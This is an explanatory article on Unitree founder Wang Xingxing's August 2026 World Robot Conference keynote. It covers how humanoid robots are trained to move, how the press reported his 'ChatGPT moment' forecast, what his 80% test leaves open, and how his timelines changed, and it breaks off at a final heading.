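# "From Exhibits to Products": Wang Xingxing on what humanoid robots still lack

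## What are Unitree's humanoid robots, and how do they learn to move?

Unitree Robotics, based in Hangzhou, China, makes four-legged "robot dogs" and humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people. Some industry counts of humanoids also include robots with two arms on a wheeled base. Wang Xingxing, an engineer born in 1990, founded the company in 2016 and still runs it. On 20 August 2026, the day after Unitree's shares began trading in Shanghai, he said in a keynote at the World Robot Conference in Beijing that humanoids were not yet useful at scale because their AI was not good enough.

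The World Robot Conference, a yearly trade fair and congress, drew more than 300 exhibitors with over 3,000 products in 2026, according to Li's *Robotics Wows the World at WRC 2026* (2026). Unitree's stand was one of the main attractions on the opening day. ABC News' *From robot dogs to helpers, China puts robotics ambitions on display* (2026) describes robots that boxed and danced, and one that played ping pong against a person. Housework is much harder for a robot than these performances, though spectators might assume the opposite, and the reason has to do with how engineers train a robot to box or dance.

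### The company and its robots

Wang told the company's history in a speech at the same conference a year earlier, available in English in Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025). As a first-year student in 2009, he built a small two-legged robot for about 200 yuan and concluded that humanoids were too difficult technically and commercially, so he turned to four-legged robots. Between 2013 and 2016, he developed a robot dog called XDog for 10,000 to 20,000 yuan, when most of the field relied on expensive, bulky industrial motors. XDog won second place in a Shanghai competition, and the prize money was Unitree's first capital.

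For years afterwards Wang refused to make humanoids. He changed his mind because customers were already paying deposits in 2022 for a Unitree humanoid that did not exist. Work began in early 2023, and the first model, the H1, took a little over six months. It is the size of an adult, about 180 cm tall and 47 kg. The G1 followed in 2024, at about 132 cm and 35 kg, with a base price of 99,000 yuan (roughly $14,000). Many research groups now use it as their test machine. The R1, released in July 2025, weighs 25 kg and had a base price of 39,900 yuan. A second adult-sized model, the H2, came out that October. Most of the revenue from these robots has so far come from research and education.

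Chinese robot makers commonly divide a humanoid into three parts. The body is the frame, joints and motors. The "cerebellum", named after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement, is the software for balance and motion control. The "cerebrum" is the software that interprets a scene or an instruction and plans what to do. Embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts through a physical body, covers both kinds of software. Unitree ships its robots with a working cerebellum, but its own general-purpose cerebrum was still in pilot tests in March 2026, at sites such as the company's factory.

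### From a recorded kick to a robot's kick

A dance or kung fu routine relies almost entirely on the cerebellum. To create one, engineers have to produce a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Research groups have published their methods in detail, and the methods closely resemble one another.

Learning a movement starts with a recording of a person. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) took 12,175 usable clips of people walking, dancing, stretching and handling objects from existing motion-capture collections. The recording can also be ordinary video. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) provides 848 martial arts samples taken from footage of athletes, including a 720-degree aerial spin that ends in a kick. Each sample is a list of poses, 30 for every second. A pose consists of three numbers for the robot's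 position, four for its orientation and 29 for the angles of its joints.

Engineers have to adapt those poses to the robot, whose limbs differ in length from the performer's, in a step called retargeting. A common error in this step is that the robot's foot slides along the floor where the performer's foot stood still. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) describes a correction step that uses physics to hold the foot in place. Policies trained on the corrected motions had a mean global position error of about 87 mm, compared with 103 mm for policies trained on the uncorrected ones.

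The recording does not contain the thing the robot most needs, which is how hard each motor should push at each moment. The policy finds that out by reinforcement learning, or trial and error against a score, inside a physics simulation. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, give a typical score for a single instant:

reward = exp(−e₁/σ₁²) + exp(−e₂/σ₂²) + exp(−e₃/σ₃²) + exp(−e₄/σ₄²) − penalties

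The four errors e are the mean squared differences between the simulated robot and the reference motion in the position, orientation, velocity and rotation rate of selected body parts. Each σ is a tolerance. A perfect match scores 1 on each term, for a total of 4, and each term falls towards zero as the robot departs from the reference motion. The penalties reduce the reward for jerky commands, joints near their limits and limbs that hit each other.

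An attempt ends when the robot falls or strays too far from the reference, and the next one begins at another point in the routine. Liao and colleagues divide the routine into one-second pieces and restart more often in those where the robot has been failing, so it practises a difficult spin more than the walk leading up to it. In the simulation, they also vary the floor's friction, the joints' calibration and the robot's centre of mass, and disturb the robot at random. A policy that works under all these conditions has a fair chance of working on a real robot and a real floor, neither of which matches the simulation exactly.

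None of this requires much equipment. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman ran 8,192 simulated robots in parallel on one consumer graphics card, and a training run took about 25 hours. They then put the finished policy on a physical G1 without further training. Liao and colleagues used a similar approach for cartwheels, sprints and jumping spins. The task has become standard enough that *RLE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI coding agents, includes an exercise in which agents must make a simulated G1 reproduce 20 seconds of a recorded dance without falling over.

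Unitree's account of its own stage work is shorter but similar. Its robots performed vaults on China's Spring Festival television gala in February 2026. The company said it ran hundreds of millions of training iterations in simulation and then made fine adjustments on the real machines, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Drunken Boxing to Vaulting* (2026).

### How fixed is a fixed routine?

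During the performance, the policy keeps receiving the next piece of the recording. In Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's system it works 50 times a second. Its other inputs are the robot's rate of rotation, the direction of gravity, the angles and speeds of the joints, its own previous command and a short history of all these. There is no camera among them. The policy's output is a set of small corrections, and the motors aim for

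target joint angle = recorded joint angle + scaled correction

"Playback" therefore describes the sequence of movements fairly, but it is misleading about balance, which the policy has to recover continuously. The robot adjusts if somebody shoves it, but those inputs don't register whether somebody has moved the stage.

Even on an empty floor, a robot without outside information can drift out of position. In simulation, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's main policy left the robot's body on average about 20 cm from its position in the recording, although the limbs were within about 4 cm of their intended positions. That much drift matters little for one dancer, but it is a problem for dozens of robots in formation. Unitree addressed this for the 2026 gala, according to its press release *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026). Each robot combined readings from its joints and motion sensors with those of a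 laser scanner to work out where it was, and adjusted its position while it performed. The release's string of "world firsts" deserves some caution, but the technique is a plausible solution to a known problem.

In the 2025 speech, Wang said that Unitree's robots could learn any motion. But he said each dance was a fixed sequence that needed motion data collected in advance and couldn't be adjusted or interrupted once it was running. He called this an older generation of technology. The newer software for Unitree's robot boxing matches could link 15 to 20 moves in random order and keep going after a blow.

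Research has loosened the constraint further. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman held back 1,024 clips from training, and their policies followed all of them in simulation without a fall. Liao and colleagues trained a second model to recombine learned movements, so that a robot could walk to a chosen point, follow joystick commands or steer around an obstacle without a recording of that path. But someone still has to supply either the motion or a goal simple enough to write as a formula, such as the distance to a point on the floor.

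### Fetching a bottle of water

Suppose a robot is told to "bring me the bottle of water from the kitchen". Nobody has recorded the correct movement, because it depends on where the bottle is. The robot has to find the bottle in a camera image, perhaps half hidden behind a cereal box, and distinguish it from the bottle of vinegar beside it. Then it has to decide where to stand, which hand to use and where to grip. When it touches the bottle, it can only estimate the weight, stiffness and slipperiness, and a small error can knock the bottle over.

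Roboticists call this kind of work manipulation, meaning the handling of objects, as opposed to walking, running or dancing. Contact is a large part of the difference. A dancing robot mostly touches a floor, and engineers can cover the likely range of floors by varying one friction setting, but they can't cover the contents of a kitchen so easily. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman also note that a policy can follow a motion accurately and still be unable to keep up a meaningful push or pull, so they tested a version of the training that applied random forces to the robot's hands.

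Scoring is also a problem. When the robot is learning the dance, the simulation can compare its movements with the recording at every instant and give partial credit. The obvious way to score the bottle task is to give one point on delivery and nothing before, but a robot that starts with random movements may never earn that point.

For this reason developers often begin with imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. An operator might use a remote control to make the robot pick up a bottle a few hundred times while a computer records the camera images and arm movements. Training then adjusts the policy until it produces the operator's movement when it receives the same image. The kung fu pipeline also copies a person, but a video of an athlete shows only how the movement looks, so the robot has to learn the commands that produce it through reinforcement learning.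 The remote-control recording already includes the commands for the robot's arms.

Reinforcement learning can still help with manipulation, for example by rewarding a simulated hand for every second it holds a bottle upright. Wang complained in 2025 that in robotics such training starts from scratch with each new task, whereas a language model builds on what it has already learned. This is no longer quite true for motion tracking, since one of Amadio and Mingo Hoffman's training runs covered 11,151 different motions. But learning to track motions doesn't teach a policy how to handle objects.

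Many groups connect the instruction with the movement using a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a single network that takes in camera images and a written or spoken instruction and produces robot movements. Given a picture of the kitchen counter and the words "pick up the bottle", it outputs the next motion of the arm, with no separate program for recognising bottles or planning a path. Unitree has released an open-source VLA model called UnifoLM-VLA-0.

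A world model instead predicts how a scene will change, often as video, and a robot can use the prediction to choose or generate its actions. Wang described a 2024 experiment in which Unitree trained a model to generate a video of a robot carrying out a task, then used the video to control a real robot. He said that the pictures only had to be good enough to drive the movements, not beautiful, and that the method needed a lot of computing power.

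Outside the laboratory, the test that matters for any of these methods is generalisation, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A robot that has practised picking up one clear plastic bottle from one table generalises if it can also pick up a green glass bottle from a crowded shelf in an unfamiliar house. The held-out dances also tested generalisation, but only to new motions, and the robot was given a complete description of each correct motion, which it would not have when picking up the bottle.

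### What a sprint record measures

Humanoid robots became much faster runners during 2026. Hu (2026), in *China's Unitree Sets 10 m/s Humanoid Robot Record; Industry Debates Practicality*, puts the H1's record at 3.3 metres per second in August 2025 and 10 in April 2026. By August 2026, Unitree had a prototype nicknamed "Superman" that reached 12.66 metres per second and could jump two metres from a standing start, according to a company video described in Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026). Later that month, at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot from the company X-Humanoid ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. Rojas (2026), in *A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds*, reports a faster run at the same games, after which the robot slammed into a padded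 wall with sparks coming from its waist.

These are real advances in motors, structure and balance, but they are little evidence of household skill, because a sprint leaves out nearly everything that makes the bottle difficult. The track is flat and known in advance, the robot repeats one cycle of movement, and it has no object to identify or touch. Engineers can also design the robot for the event. Unitree removed the H1's head and hands for the April record. In *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, Popa (2026) reports that the phone maker Honor lengthened its sprinter's legs by 10 cm before the games. Roboticists in the article point out that folding laundry is much harder for a machine than running fast along a track it already knows.

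Wang, however, argues that advanced mobility is a prerequisite for complex tasks, according to The Standard's *Unitree H1 sets 10ms global speed record*. Zhou Di, an expert on a Chinese science ministry list whom Hu interviewed, expects extreme tests to improve the balance and reaction times that robots will need in unpredictable surroundings. Both are probably right that a robot can't do household tasks if it falls over on the way to them. But better mobility doesn't give robots the hand skills they still lack. Zheng Lei, an economist at a financial technology company, told Hu that picking up shards of glass was still a challenge for the industry.

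## What did Wang say in the keynote?

Wang titled the keynote "From Exhibit to Product: The Next Decade of the Humanoid Robot Industry". An exhibit here is a robot people come to watch, and a product is one somebody buys because it does a job. He said humanoids are still mostly exhibits because they cannot cope with unfamiliar objects and places, and he was fairly open about how far this applied to Unitree's own robots.

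Two Chinese transcripts give the speech at length. 网易智能, the technology desk of the internet company NetEase, published *王兴兴谈具身智能"ChatGPT时刻* (2026) within hours. The electronics trade magazine 电子产品世界 published *从展品走向产品，王兴兴预判人形机器人的下一个十年* (2026) at the end of October, with slides and an editor's comments. The transcripts match closely in substance but differ in some dates and phrases.

### The argument in seven steps

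Wang did not present the speech as an argument. He moved between company history, product videos and predictions, and the reasoning comes in pieces among them. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. The aim is for robots to work in factories and homes. Wang was proud of the kung fu act at the February gala, for which Unitree had recorded several dozen moves in advance, but he said that most of the company's AI staff were working on getting robots to do useful jobs.
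2. Unitree has tested robots in such jobs but is holding back from a large-scale rollout. It worked with a car factory in 2024 and has run trials in its own factory. Wang wants the technology to generalise better before the company goes further.
3. The robots fall short in two ways. They can do some simple assembly, but less efficiently than a person, and they need fresh training for every new task.
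4. Even a task they have learned can go wrong. After enough data collection and training in a fixed setting, a model's success rate can approach 100%, but it drops severely when the objects or surroundings change slightly. Wang said that this was a worldwide problem.
5. The cause is a mismatch between the AI model's inputs and outputs and the physical world. A robot told to move an object usually gets the general movement right, then goes wrong in the last few centimetres or millimetres.
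6. The industry can solve this within years. Wang expects a "ChatGPT moment", the point at which robots become general enough for sudden mass adoption, in two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest. His mark for it is a robot that completes about 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar place.
7. AI can speed up the work. Unitree is developing a self-evolution loop, in which an AI coding agent writes control code, tests it in simulation and on real robots, and rewrites it in response to scores from people and AI models.

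Wang's account of today's robots draws on Unitree's own trials, and he had little commercial reason to exaggerate the failures. His explanation of those failures is more open to question. An error of a few millimetres can explain why a robot drops a bottle, but not why it is slow. It also doesn't obviously explain why a robot that has learned to fit one part needs new training before it can pack a box. When he discussed his demonstrations, Wang instead attributed their lack of speed and smoothness to the robot having to run its AI model again at every step.

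Wang also called two things the "biggest bottleneck": weak generalisation and the mismatch with the physical world. The seven steps treat the mismatch as the cause of the weak generalisation, as Wang did. He said robot models generalised less well because a robot picks up some error each time, whereas a language model works entirely in digital codes and loses nothing between input and output.

The forecast has the least support. Wang said that the industry would "certainly" solve the mismatch in the next few years and that it only needed time, but he didn't explain why. The claim is also hard to reconcile with a slow case of ten years, unless he expects a long delay between solving the mismatch and reaching the 80% mark.

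The role of data in Wang's argument is unclear. He said that a robot company has as much AI as it has data, especially high-quality data, and that Unitree was collecting its own and working with other companies to collect more. A year earlier, he had complained that the industry paid too much attention to data and too little to models (Zhang, 2025, *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in 3–5 Years*). He did not explain in August how more data would correct an error in the last few millimetres.

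### What the videos showed

Wang played videos of three systems that come closer to the stated aim than a kung fu routine. In one, a person tells a robot to hold both arms out level, walk forward a few steps and return to where it started. Nobody recorded these movements beforehand. Software recognises the words and sends them to a remote server, where an AI model generates a movement. The system then checks the movement for problems and passes it to the robot. The whole process takes a few seconds.

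This removes one limit of the stage routines, since a sentence replaces the performer's recording. But Wang said the same sentence could produce a slightly different movement from day to day. That hardly matters when a robot is waving its arms, but it would probably be a problem in a factory. He also said that this system only generated movement and could not do any work.

The second video showed a robot tidying a meeting room after someone had messed it up. A single model switches between the seven or eight different tasks involved. The model is "end-to-end", with no separate programs for the stages between sensing and moving. Wang said that the robot could carry on when somebody interfered, and that the video was shot in a single take.

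Wang acknowledged that the robot worked slowly and that its movements were not very smooth. He mentioned only in passing that Unitree had mainly collected data and trained the robot in one meeting room, which is a more important limit. The video is therefore good evidence that the robot can handle a new arrangement of a familiar room, but not that it could tidy a different meeting room. Wang himself said that success rates collapse when the surroundings change.

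In the third video, a person addresses the robot by a nickname, Benben, and asks it to put the medicine box "on top". The robot answers that it will move the blue box from the third shelf. The person then asks how many boxes it can see, and it replies that there are three, one red, one blue and one yellow. In the published transcript, the person doesn't specify a colour or a shelf, so either the robot worked out which box they meant or part of the exchange is missing. Wang said that this robot, too, could cope with interference and was not carrying out a fixed movement. However, the test was easier than finding the right packet in a bathroom cabinet full of similar white ones, because the three boxes were different colours.

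Of the three, the meeting-room robot is the closest to being a product. Wang argued that every company has meeting rooms and that tidying them is useful and not especially difficult, which is a sensible way to choose a first job. He didn't announce a price or a date for it. The medicine-box robot is also a step toward a product, but the robot that moves on command and the new sprinter are still exhibits. Unitree built the sprinter in a little over three months and had not formally released it.

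Wang also talked about robots that people can buy, but none of them has to do tasks like finding the right bottle in somebody's kitchen, which is the central problem in the speech. Customers can order the As2, a small robot dog, on the Chinese shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. The As2-W, a version with wheels on its legs, weighs about 20 kg, and Wang hopes that people will use it on hikes. The GD01, which is more than three metres tall and carries a person, starts at 3.9 million yuan (roughly $550,000). Wang compared it to an off-road vehicle and said that it was not for homes or cities.

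### The missing figures

Wang gave exact numbers for running speed and weight, but hardly any for work. For the meeting room, he did not report how often the robot finished the job, how long it took or how long a person would have needed. An uncut video rules out some kinds of flattering editing, but it doesn't reveal how many attempts came before it. He also gave no figure for:

- how much less efficient Unitree's robots are than people at assembly
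- how long it takes to retrain a robot for a new task
- how far the success rate falls when an object or a room changes
- how many robots have worked in the car factory or in Unitree's own plant

The last two matter most. "Drops severely" could mean a fall from 99% to 90%, which would be a nuisance for a factory, or a fall to 30%, which would make the robot useless there. Likewise, testing in a factory could mean a trial with two robots for a week or with 50 for a year.

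Other companies at the conference were more willing to give numbers. In *具身智能进入务实新阶段*, a report for China Securities Journal, 杨, 郑 and 王 (2026) found noticeably fewer dances and somersaults in the exhibition hall than the year before, and more robots doing jobs. At the stand of X Square Robot, a Shenzhen company, two robot arms with grippers sorted parcels of random size, shape, material and weight. Their top speed was 1,816 parcels an hour, or about one every two seconds. The reporters noticed that visitors now asked whether a robot worked fast enough rather than what it could do.

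Gao Jiyang, founder of the robot company Galaxea, spoke in the same forum as Wang. He estimated that robots work at about 70 to 80% of human efficiency, 路 (2026) reports in *具身智能核心商业模式将以Token销售为主* for China Electronics News. Gao also said that training a robot for a long task takes about ten hours if the robot already has a general model, and that the industry could cut this to one hour in 2027.

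The companies reported these figures themselves, and the parcel sorter is a pair of arms at a fixed station, so the figures don't prove that Unitree's rivals are ahead. A buyer can at least check them or compare them with a human sorter's performance. Wang spoke more candidly about failure than most people do in sales talks, but an outsider can't tell from his descriptions how close the meeting-room robot is to being worth its cost.

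### Where the accounts differ

*Robots poised for 'ChatGPT moment,' Unitree CEO says*, by Baptista, Park and Chen for Reuters, quotes Wang as saying, "We are marching towards a 'ChatGPT moment' in embodied intelligence." An edited English translation of Wang's speech by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr does not contain this line, which raises the question of whether he made the comparison with ChatGPT.

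Wang did use the phrase "the ChatGPT moment of embodied intelligence" in the keynote. Both Chinese transcripts include it in the passage about the 80% mark, and so does a quotation in 高 (2026), *王兴兴：具身智能“ChatGPT时刻”最快两三年到来*, a report for China Science Daily. The words "marching towards" probably come from the screen behind him, since 网易智能 reports that the slide used the Chinese verb, *maixiang*, and neither transcript has it in the spoken passage. Editors can also easily lose the ChatGPT comparison, as in 吴 (2026), *机器人产业最快两三年迎来爆发临界点*, a report for China Electronics News that quotes the same passage with the words "substantive breakthrough" and no mention of ChatGPT.

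The accounts also differ on Unitree's largest current investment in capital and staff. Baptista and colleagues reported that it was world models, but in both transcripts it is AI models in general. The confusion is understandable because Wang makes the remark right after saying that everyone is hearing about world models this year, and right before describing Unitree's work on them. But Unitree also develops VLA models, and the speech is not good evidence that the company is investing mainly in world models.

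The transcripts differ on when Unitree started on world models. In the one from 网易智能, the company began early in 2020, was disappointed by the end of that year, set the work aside and returned to it in 2025. The one from 电子产品世界 has the same sequence but puts the start and the disappointment in 2024. The later date is almost certainly right. In his speech at the previous year's conference, Wang described an experiment from 2024, and his remark that the company had set the work aside "for a while" fits a pause of a few months better than one of four years. Chinese speakers often shorten a year to its last two digits, so a transcriber could have misheard "24" as "20".

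Reuters also reported Wang as saying that Unitree was "lagging behind" in the real-world application of physical AI models. The nearest remark in the transcripts is about the field as a whole. While introducing the self-evolution loop, Wang said that people had been using AI to write software for years, but that its use in robotics was still relatively lacking. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the Reuters wording as an admission that Unitree had fallen behind its competitors.

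Some accounts changed the technical content. In the transcripts, Wang says that a robot picks up error each time it goes from input to output. 高 says these errors accumulate from one cycle to the next, which is a stronger claim about how robots fail. Asia Business Daily's *Unitree Chairman* (2026) describes the self-evolution loop as software for programming movements in advance and simulating them before a test on a real robot. Engineers have done that for years. Wang's new idea is that an AI agent would write the program, look up the latest research and use the test results to improve its own code.

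The wording of the 80% mark also varies. In one sentence Wang refers to "any" unfamiliar environment, and in another, found in only one of the two transcripts, he refers to 80% of unfamiliar scenes. The second version is easier to meet because it allows a robot to fail completely in one unfamiliar scene in five.

### Why some headlines had robots "poised" and others "years from" a breakthrough

Reuters described robots in its headline as "poised for" their ChatGPT moment. The next day, Fortune reported that the CEO said they were "still years from" it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Both outlets were reporting the same speech, without inventing anything.

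The reports disagree mostly because Wang's forecast ranged from two to ten years, which let editors choose either end. Asia Business Daily chose the near end and wrote of a ChatGPT moment "Possible Within 2-3 Years". Fortune quotes the whole range in its text but emphasises the wait in its headline. ITBear's *宇树科技王兴兴：人形机器人待技术突破，预计十年内可入大众市场* (2026), citing Bloomberg, treated the far end optimistically, reporting that humanoids would enter the mass consumer market within ten years, provided that they overcame their practical limits.

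The phrase "marching towards" added to the confusion, because in English it suggests steady progress towards something already in sight, without indicating how far off it is. RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, ran a version of the Reuters story as *Unitree boss says 'ChatGPT moment' closer for industry* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Unitree CEO predicts AI breakthrough for humanoid robots* used the same story, but its summary tried to include both points, that humanoids were far from mass deployment and that they could see a major breakthrough within two to three years. Reuters had put a second heading halfway down its report, to the effect that the big leap in software was still a few years away.

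Journalists also judged the forecast against different benchmarks. Fortune's reporter compared it with the 460% rise in Unitree's shares and Wang's statement in 2025 that the breakthrough would take five years at most, so a slow case of ten years looked like a retreat. The Next Web put an optimistic headline, *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’*, on an article about a chief executive lowering expectations. A reader who looked only at the dates in the speech might not have noticed the change. Four weeks earlier, at a forum in Xi'an, Wang had given only the fast case of two to three years, according to 任 (2026), in *王兴兴：具身智能的“ChatGPT时刻”有望两三年内到来*.

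"Years from" is more accurate than "poised", which suggests that the breakthrough could come at any moment. Wang did not claim that, and even his best case was two years off, while his worst was ten. But a headline about the wait alone leaves out his confidence about the future. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Reuters that Wang had been "notably sober about current capabilities", but Wang was much more confident about what would come next. According to 高, he said, looking back over the industry's past ten years, that progress from here would be a little faster than he had estimated.

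## What would count as the breakthrough, and when does Wang expect it?

The two wordings of the 80% test in Wang's keynote set different standards. In the first, a robot taken to any unfamiliar place, such as a home, completes about 80% of tasks there. In the second, the robot completes about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places, following spoken or written instructions. Only one of the two transcripts has the second wording, but Wang almost certainly used it. Yicai reported it the same morning, and he repeated it in a speech in Hangzhou on 24 September, according to 财联社's *王兴兴发声，事关机器人核心瓶颈* (2026).

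### How far apart are the two versions?

Suppose a company tries a robot in 100 unfamiliar homes, with ten requests in each. The any-place version requires the robot to complete about eight requests in every home, or 800 of the 1,000. The double-80% version requires that in only 80 of the homes, so the robot could fail every request in the other 20 and still pass, with 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of all requests completed.

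A company might instead report one average for all the homes, which would not settle either version. Three imaginary robots show why:

| Robot | Success rate by home | Average | Any-place version | Double-80% version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% in every home | 80% | passes | passes |
| B | 80% in four homes out of five, 0% in the rest | 64% | fails | passes |
| C | 100% in half the homes, 60% in the other half | 80% | fails | fails |

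Robot B would be awkward to sell. It would probably fail mostly in homes with stairs, a dog or a badly lit kitchen, and buyers there would have a machine that does nothing.

Wang may not have meant to draw a distinction, since he has changed the test several times. His August 2025 version had no percentage. He said the moment would come when a robot could enter an unfamiliar room and, after a simple command, take someone a bottle of water or tidy up (Geopolitechs' translation). *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (Liu and Qiao, 2025) reports a harder version, from an interview at the same conference, in which the person waiting for the water sits in a large group.

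Wang was already using the 80% figure on 5 November 2025, when he spoke at the Hongqiao forum in Shanghai. He added that the robot should never have seen the room or the objects before, according to 陈, 张 and colleagues (2025), in *王兴兴:我们一直在推进让机器人“真的干活”*. This test was a little stricter than anything in the keynote because it explicitly ruled out familiar objects. The Next Web traces the double-80% version to this forum, but the long quotations in 陈 and colleagues contain only the any-place version.

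### What the test leaves open

In the transcript from 网易智能, Wang called the double-80% version a very simple measure. It is simple to state, but two honest teams could apply it to the same robot and get opposite results.

They would first have to agree on the tasks. Wang's examples in November 2025 were fetching a glass of water and carrying something to a reporter. A list of errands like these is much easier than one that includes cooking, ironing and changing a bed. "80% of tasks" is also ambiguous. It could mean that any request has a four-in-five chance of success, or that the robot reliably does four out of five kinds of chore and always fails at the fifth. Most owners would prefer the reliable robot, because they would soon learn what not to ask for. Wang spoke of a "success rate" in November, which suggests he meant the four-in-five chance, but the wording of the keynote fits both.

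He gave no time limit either, so a robot that took 40 minutes to bring a glass of water would pass. Unitree's own meeting-room robot is known to be slow.

Retries make a large difference. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, a robot that succeeds on 55% of single attempts will succeed about 80% of the time if it can try twice. With three tries, a robot needs a success rate of only about 42% per attempt to reach 80%.

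Human help could also raise a household robot's score far above what its software can do alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in his July 2026 post *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, describes the staff behind Waymo's driverless taxis. Passengers can call an agent, remote workers can tell a car to turn left instead of right, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers have left open. A household robot with that kind of support might be a perfectly good service, but we would learn little from its score about the AI model, which is what Wang says is missing.

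Finally, the test counts all failures equally. A robot fails whether it reports that it couldn't find the medicine or brings the wrong one, but people wouldn't want to live with a robot that makes the second mistake, even if it scored well overall.

### A trial that would settle it

A fair trial would be expensive but not hard to design. One version might run as follows:

- An independent referee chooses 50 homes at random. People live in them, and the developer has never seen them.
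- The residents write down what they would ask a robot to do, and the referee draws 20 requests from each list before the robot arrives.
- The robot gets one spoken instruction for each task and three times as long as a person would need. It may correct its own mistakes within that time.
- Nobody trains the robot in the home or controls it remotely.
- Any damage or danger counts as a failure, and the referee publishes every attempt.

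The homes should be lived in because, as Brooks complains, humanoid demonstrations take place on film sets made to look like homes, with wide, clear walkways and no people around.

With 1,000 attempts, the referee could estimate the overall success rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if results within a home resemble one another. Judging individual homes is harder because each has only 20 attempts. A robot with a true 80% chance at every task would complete at least 16 of the 20 in only about 63% of homes because of chance, so it would appear to fail the double-80% version while actually meeting the stricter any-place one. It would need a true success rate of about 85% to reach 16 in four homes out of five. The referee could avoid this problem by estimating statistically how much the homes differ, but if a company just counted homes, chance would considerably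 affect its result.

### Long tasks need very reliable steps

An 80% pass mark sounds lenient until one considers how many things have to go right in a single chore. To make a cup of tea, a robot has to find the kettle, grip it, carry it to the tap, turn the tap on, stop at the right level and so on. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps fail independently of one another, then

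chance of completing the task = pⁿ

For an 80% chance of finishing the task, p has to be the nth root of 0.8, which is about 98.9% per step for a 20-step task and 99.6% for a 50-step one. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time would look impressive in a demonstration of one grasp, but it would finish only 36% of the 20-step tasks and 8% of the 50-step ones.

A real robot that notices it has missed the kettle can reach for it again, which greatly lowers the success rate it needs on each attempt. If it gets one harmless second try at every step, it needs only about 89.5% per attempt over 20 steps, or 93.3% over 50. But it can't retry after dropping an egg. A second try also helps less when the cause of the failure persists. If the robot doesn't understand how a drawer opens, it will probably fail the same way twice.

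So the 80% test partly measures recovery. A robot that rarely slips could get the same score as one that often slips but detects the slip and recovers, though the first would look much better in a highlight video.

### Why a robot that passes may still not be a product

If a household made ten requests a day of a robot with an 80% success rate, two would fail each day on average, or about 730 a year. Only about one day in nine would pass without a failure. To average one failure a month, the robot would need a success rate of about 99.7%.

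路 reports that Galaxea's founder, Gao Jiyang, claims reinforcement learning on a fleet of a few dozen robots can raise success to 99.9% on tasks that companies train for. The 80% test, though, is about places where nobody has done that training.

In Hangzhou, Wang said that reaching the 80% mark would lead companies and countries to pour resources into the field. He doesn't present it as the point at which a robot is good enough to sell to everyone. On this view, 80% is good enough to convince the world that general-purpose robots will work, and the money and engineers that follow would complete their development.

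The comparison with ChatGPT fits investors fairly well, since they rushed to invest even though the chatbot made frequent mistakes. It fits users less well. Someone who got a bad answer from ChatGPT in 2022 could ignore it and ask again within seconds, but when a robot drops a dish, someone has to sweep up the broken pieces.

### What Wang has forecast since August 2025

At the 2025 World Robot Conference, Wang said that a robot might pass the bottle-of-water test within one to three years if progress was quick, and that it would take three to five years at most, according to Geopolitechs' translation. Bloomberg's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* quotes him comparing the industry to a point "one to three years before chatGPT emerged". In an interview with People's Daily that summer, he said that noticeable progress might come in three to five years, but that robots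 would take longer to enter ordinary households because of ethical and safety concerns.

Three months later, at the Hongqiao forum, he gave his shortest timescale. He hoped that Unitree or another laboratory would pass the 80% test "next year or the year after", meaning 2026 or 2027. But he cautioned that the test was a simple idea that might not be accurate, that progress on robot models had been a little slower than people had imagined, and that success in AI still depended partly on luck.

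In February 2026, Wang gave a timeline for large-scale commercial adoption, which is a separate milestone from the breakthrough. TechNode reports that he expected it in three to five years, and within a decade at most. He blamed the wait on weak generalisation, low production yields for core components and a lack of standard uses. The last two would not stop a laboratory from passing the 80% test with a single robot.

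Wang gave his widest range in the August 2026 keynote, from two to three years in the fast case to five to ten in the slow case. In the transcript from 网易智能, he begins the forecast with "I hope", as he did in November. In September, he mentioned only "the next few years".

His latest statement dates from 17 November 2026, at the APEC CEO Summit in Shenzhen. He still named generalisation as the biggest challenge, but said that this year's advances had brought the critical point into sight and that the breakthrough might come fairly soon. He said he had often wondered what would matter most if robot AI models had a major breakthrough the following year. According to Yicai, he said that companies like his now make tens of thousands of robots a year and might suddenly have to make millions or tens of millions.

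News reports differ on whether Wang was predicting a surge in 2027 or only assuming one. *直击APEC|王兴兴：人形机器人已经临近技术突破临界点* (成, 金 and 孙, 2026) calls it a key prediction. *“最激动人心”与“最紧迫”，王兴兴、李彦宏为何对AI有不同体感？* (胡 and 刘, 2026) describes it as an assumption behind a question about production, reliability and repairs. The second reading fits his quoted words better, because he was describing the problems a surge would cause without saying how likely it was.

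Converted to calendar years, the statements look like this:

| When he spoke | Subject | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Breakthrough | August 2026 to August 2028 | August 2030 at the latest |
| November 2025 | Breakthrough, as a hope | 2026 or 2027 | none given |
| February 2026 | Large-scale commercial use | 2029 to 2031 | early 2036 at the latest |
| August 2026 | Breakthrough, as a hope | August 2028 to August 2029 | 2031 to 2036 |
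| November 2026 | Breakthrough | "fairly soon", with 2027 as a hypothetical | none given |

### Did the date slip, widen or come back?

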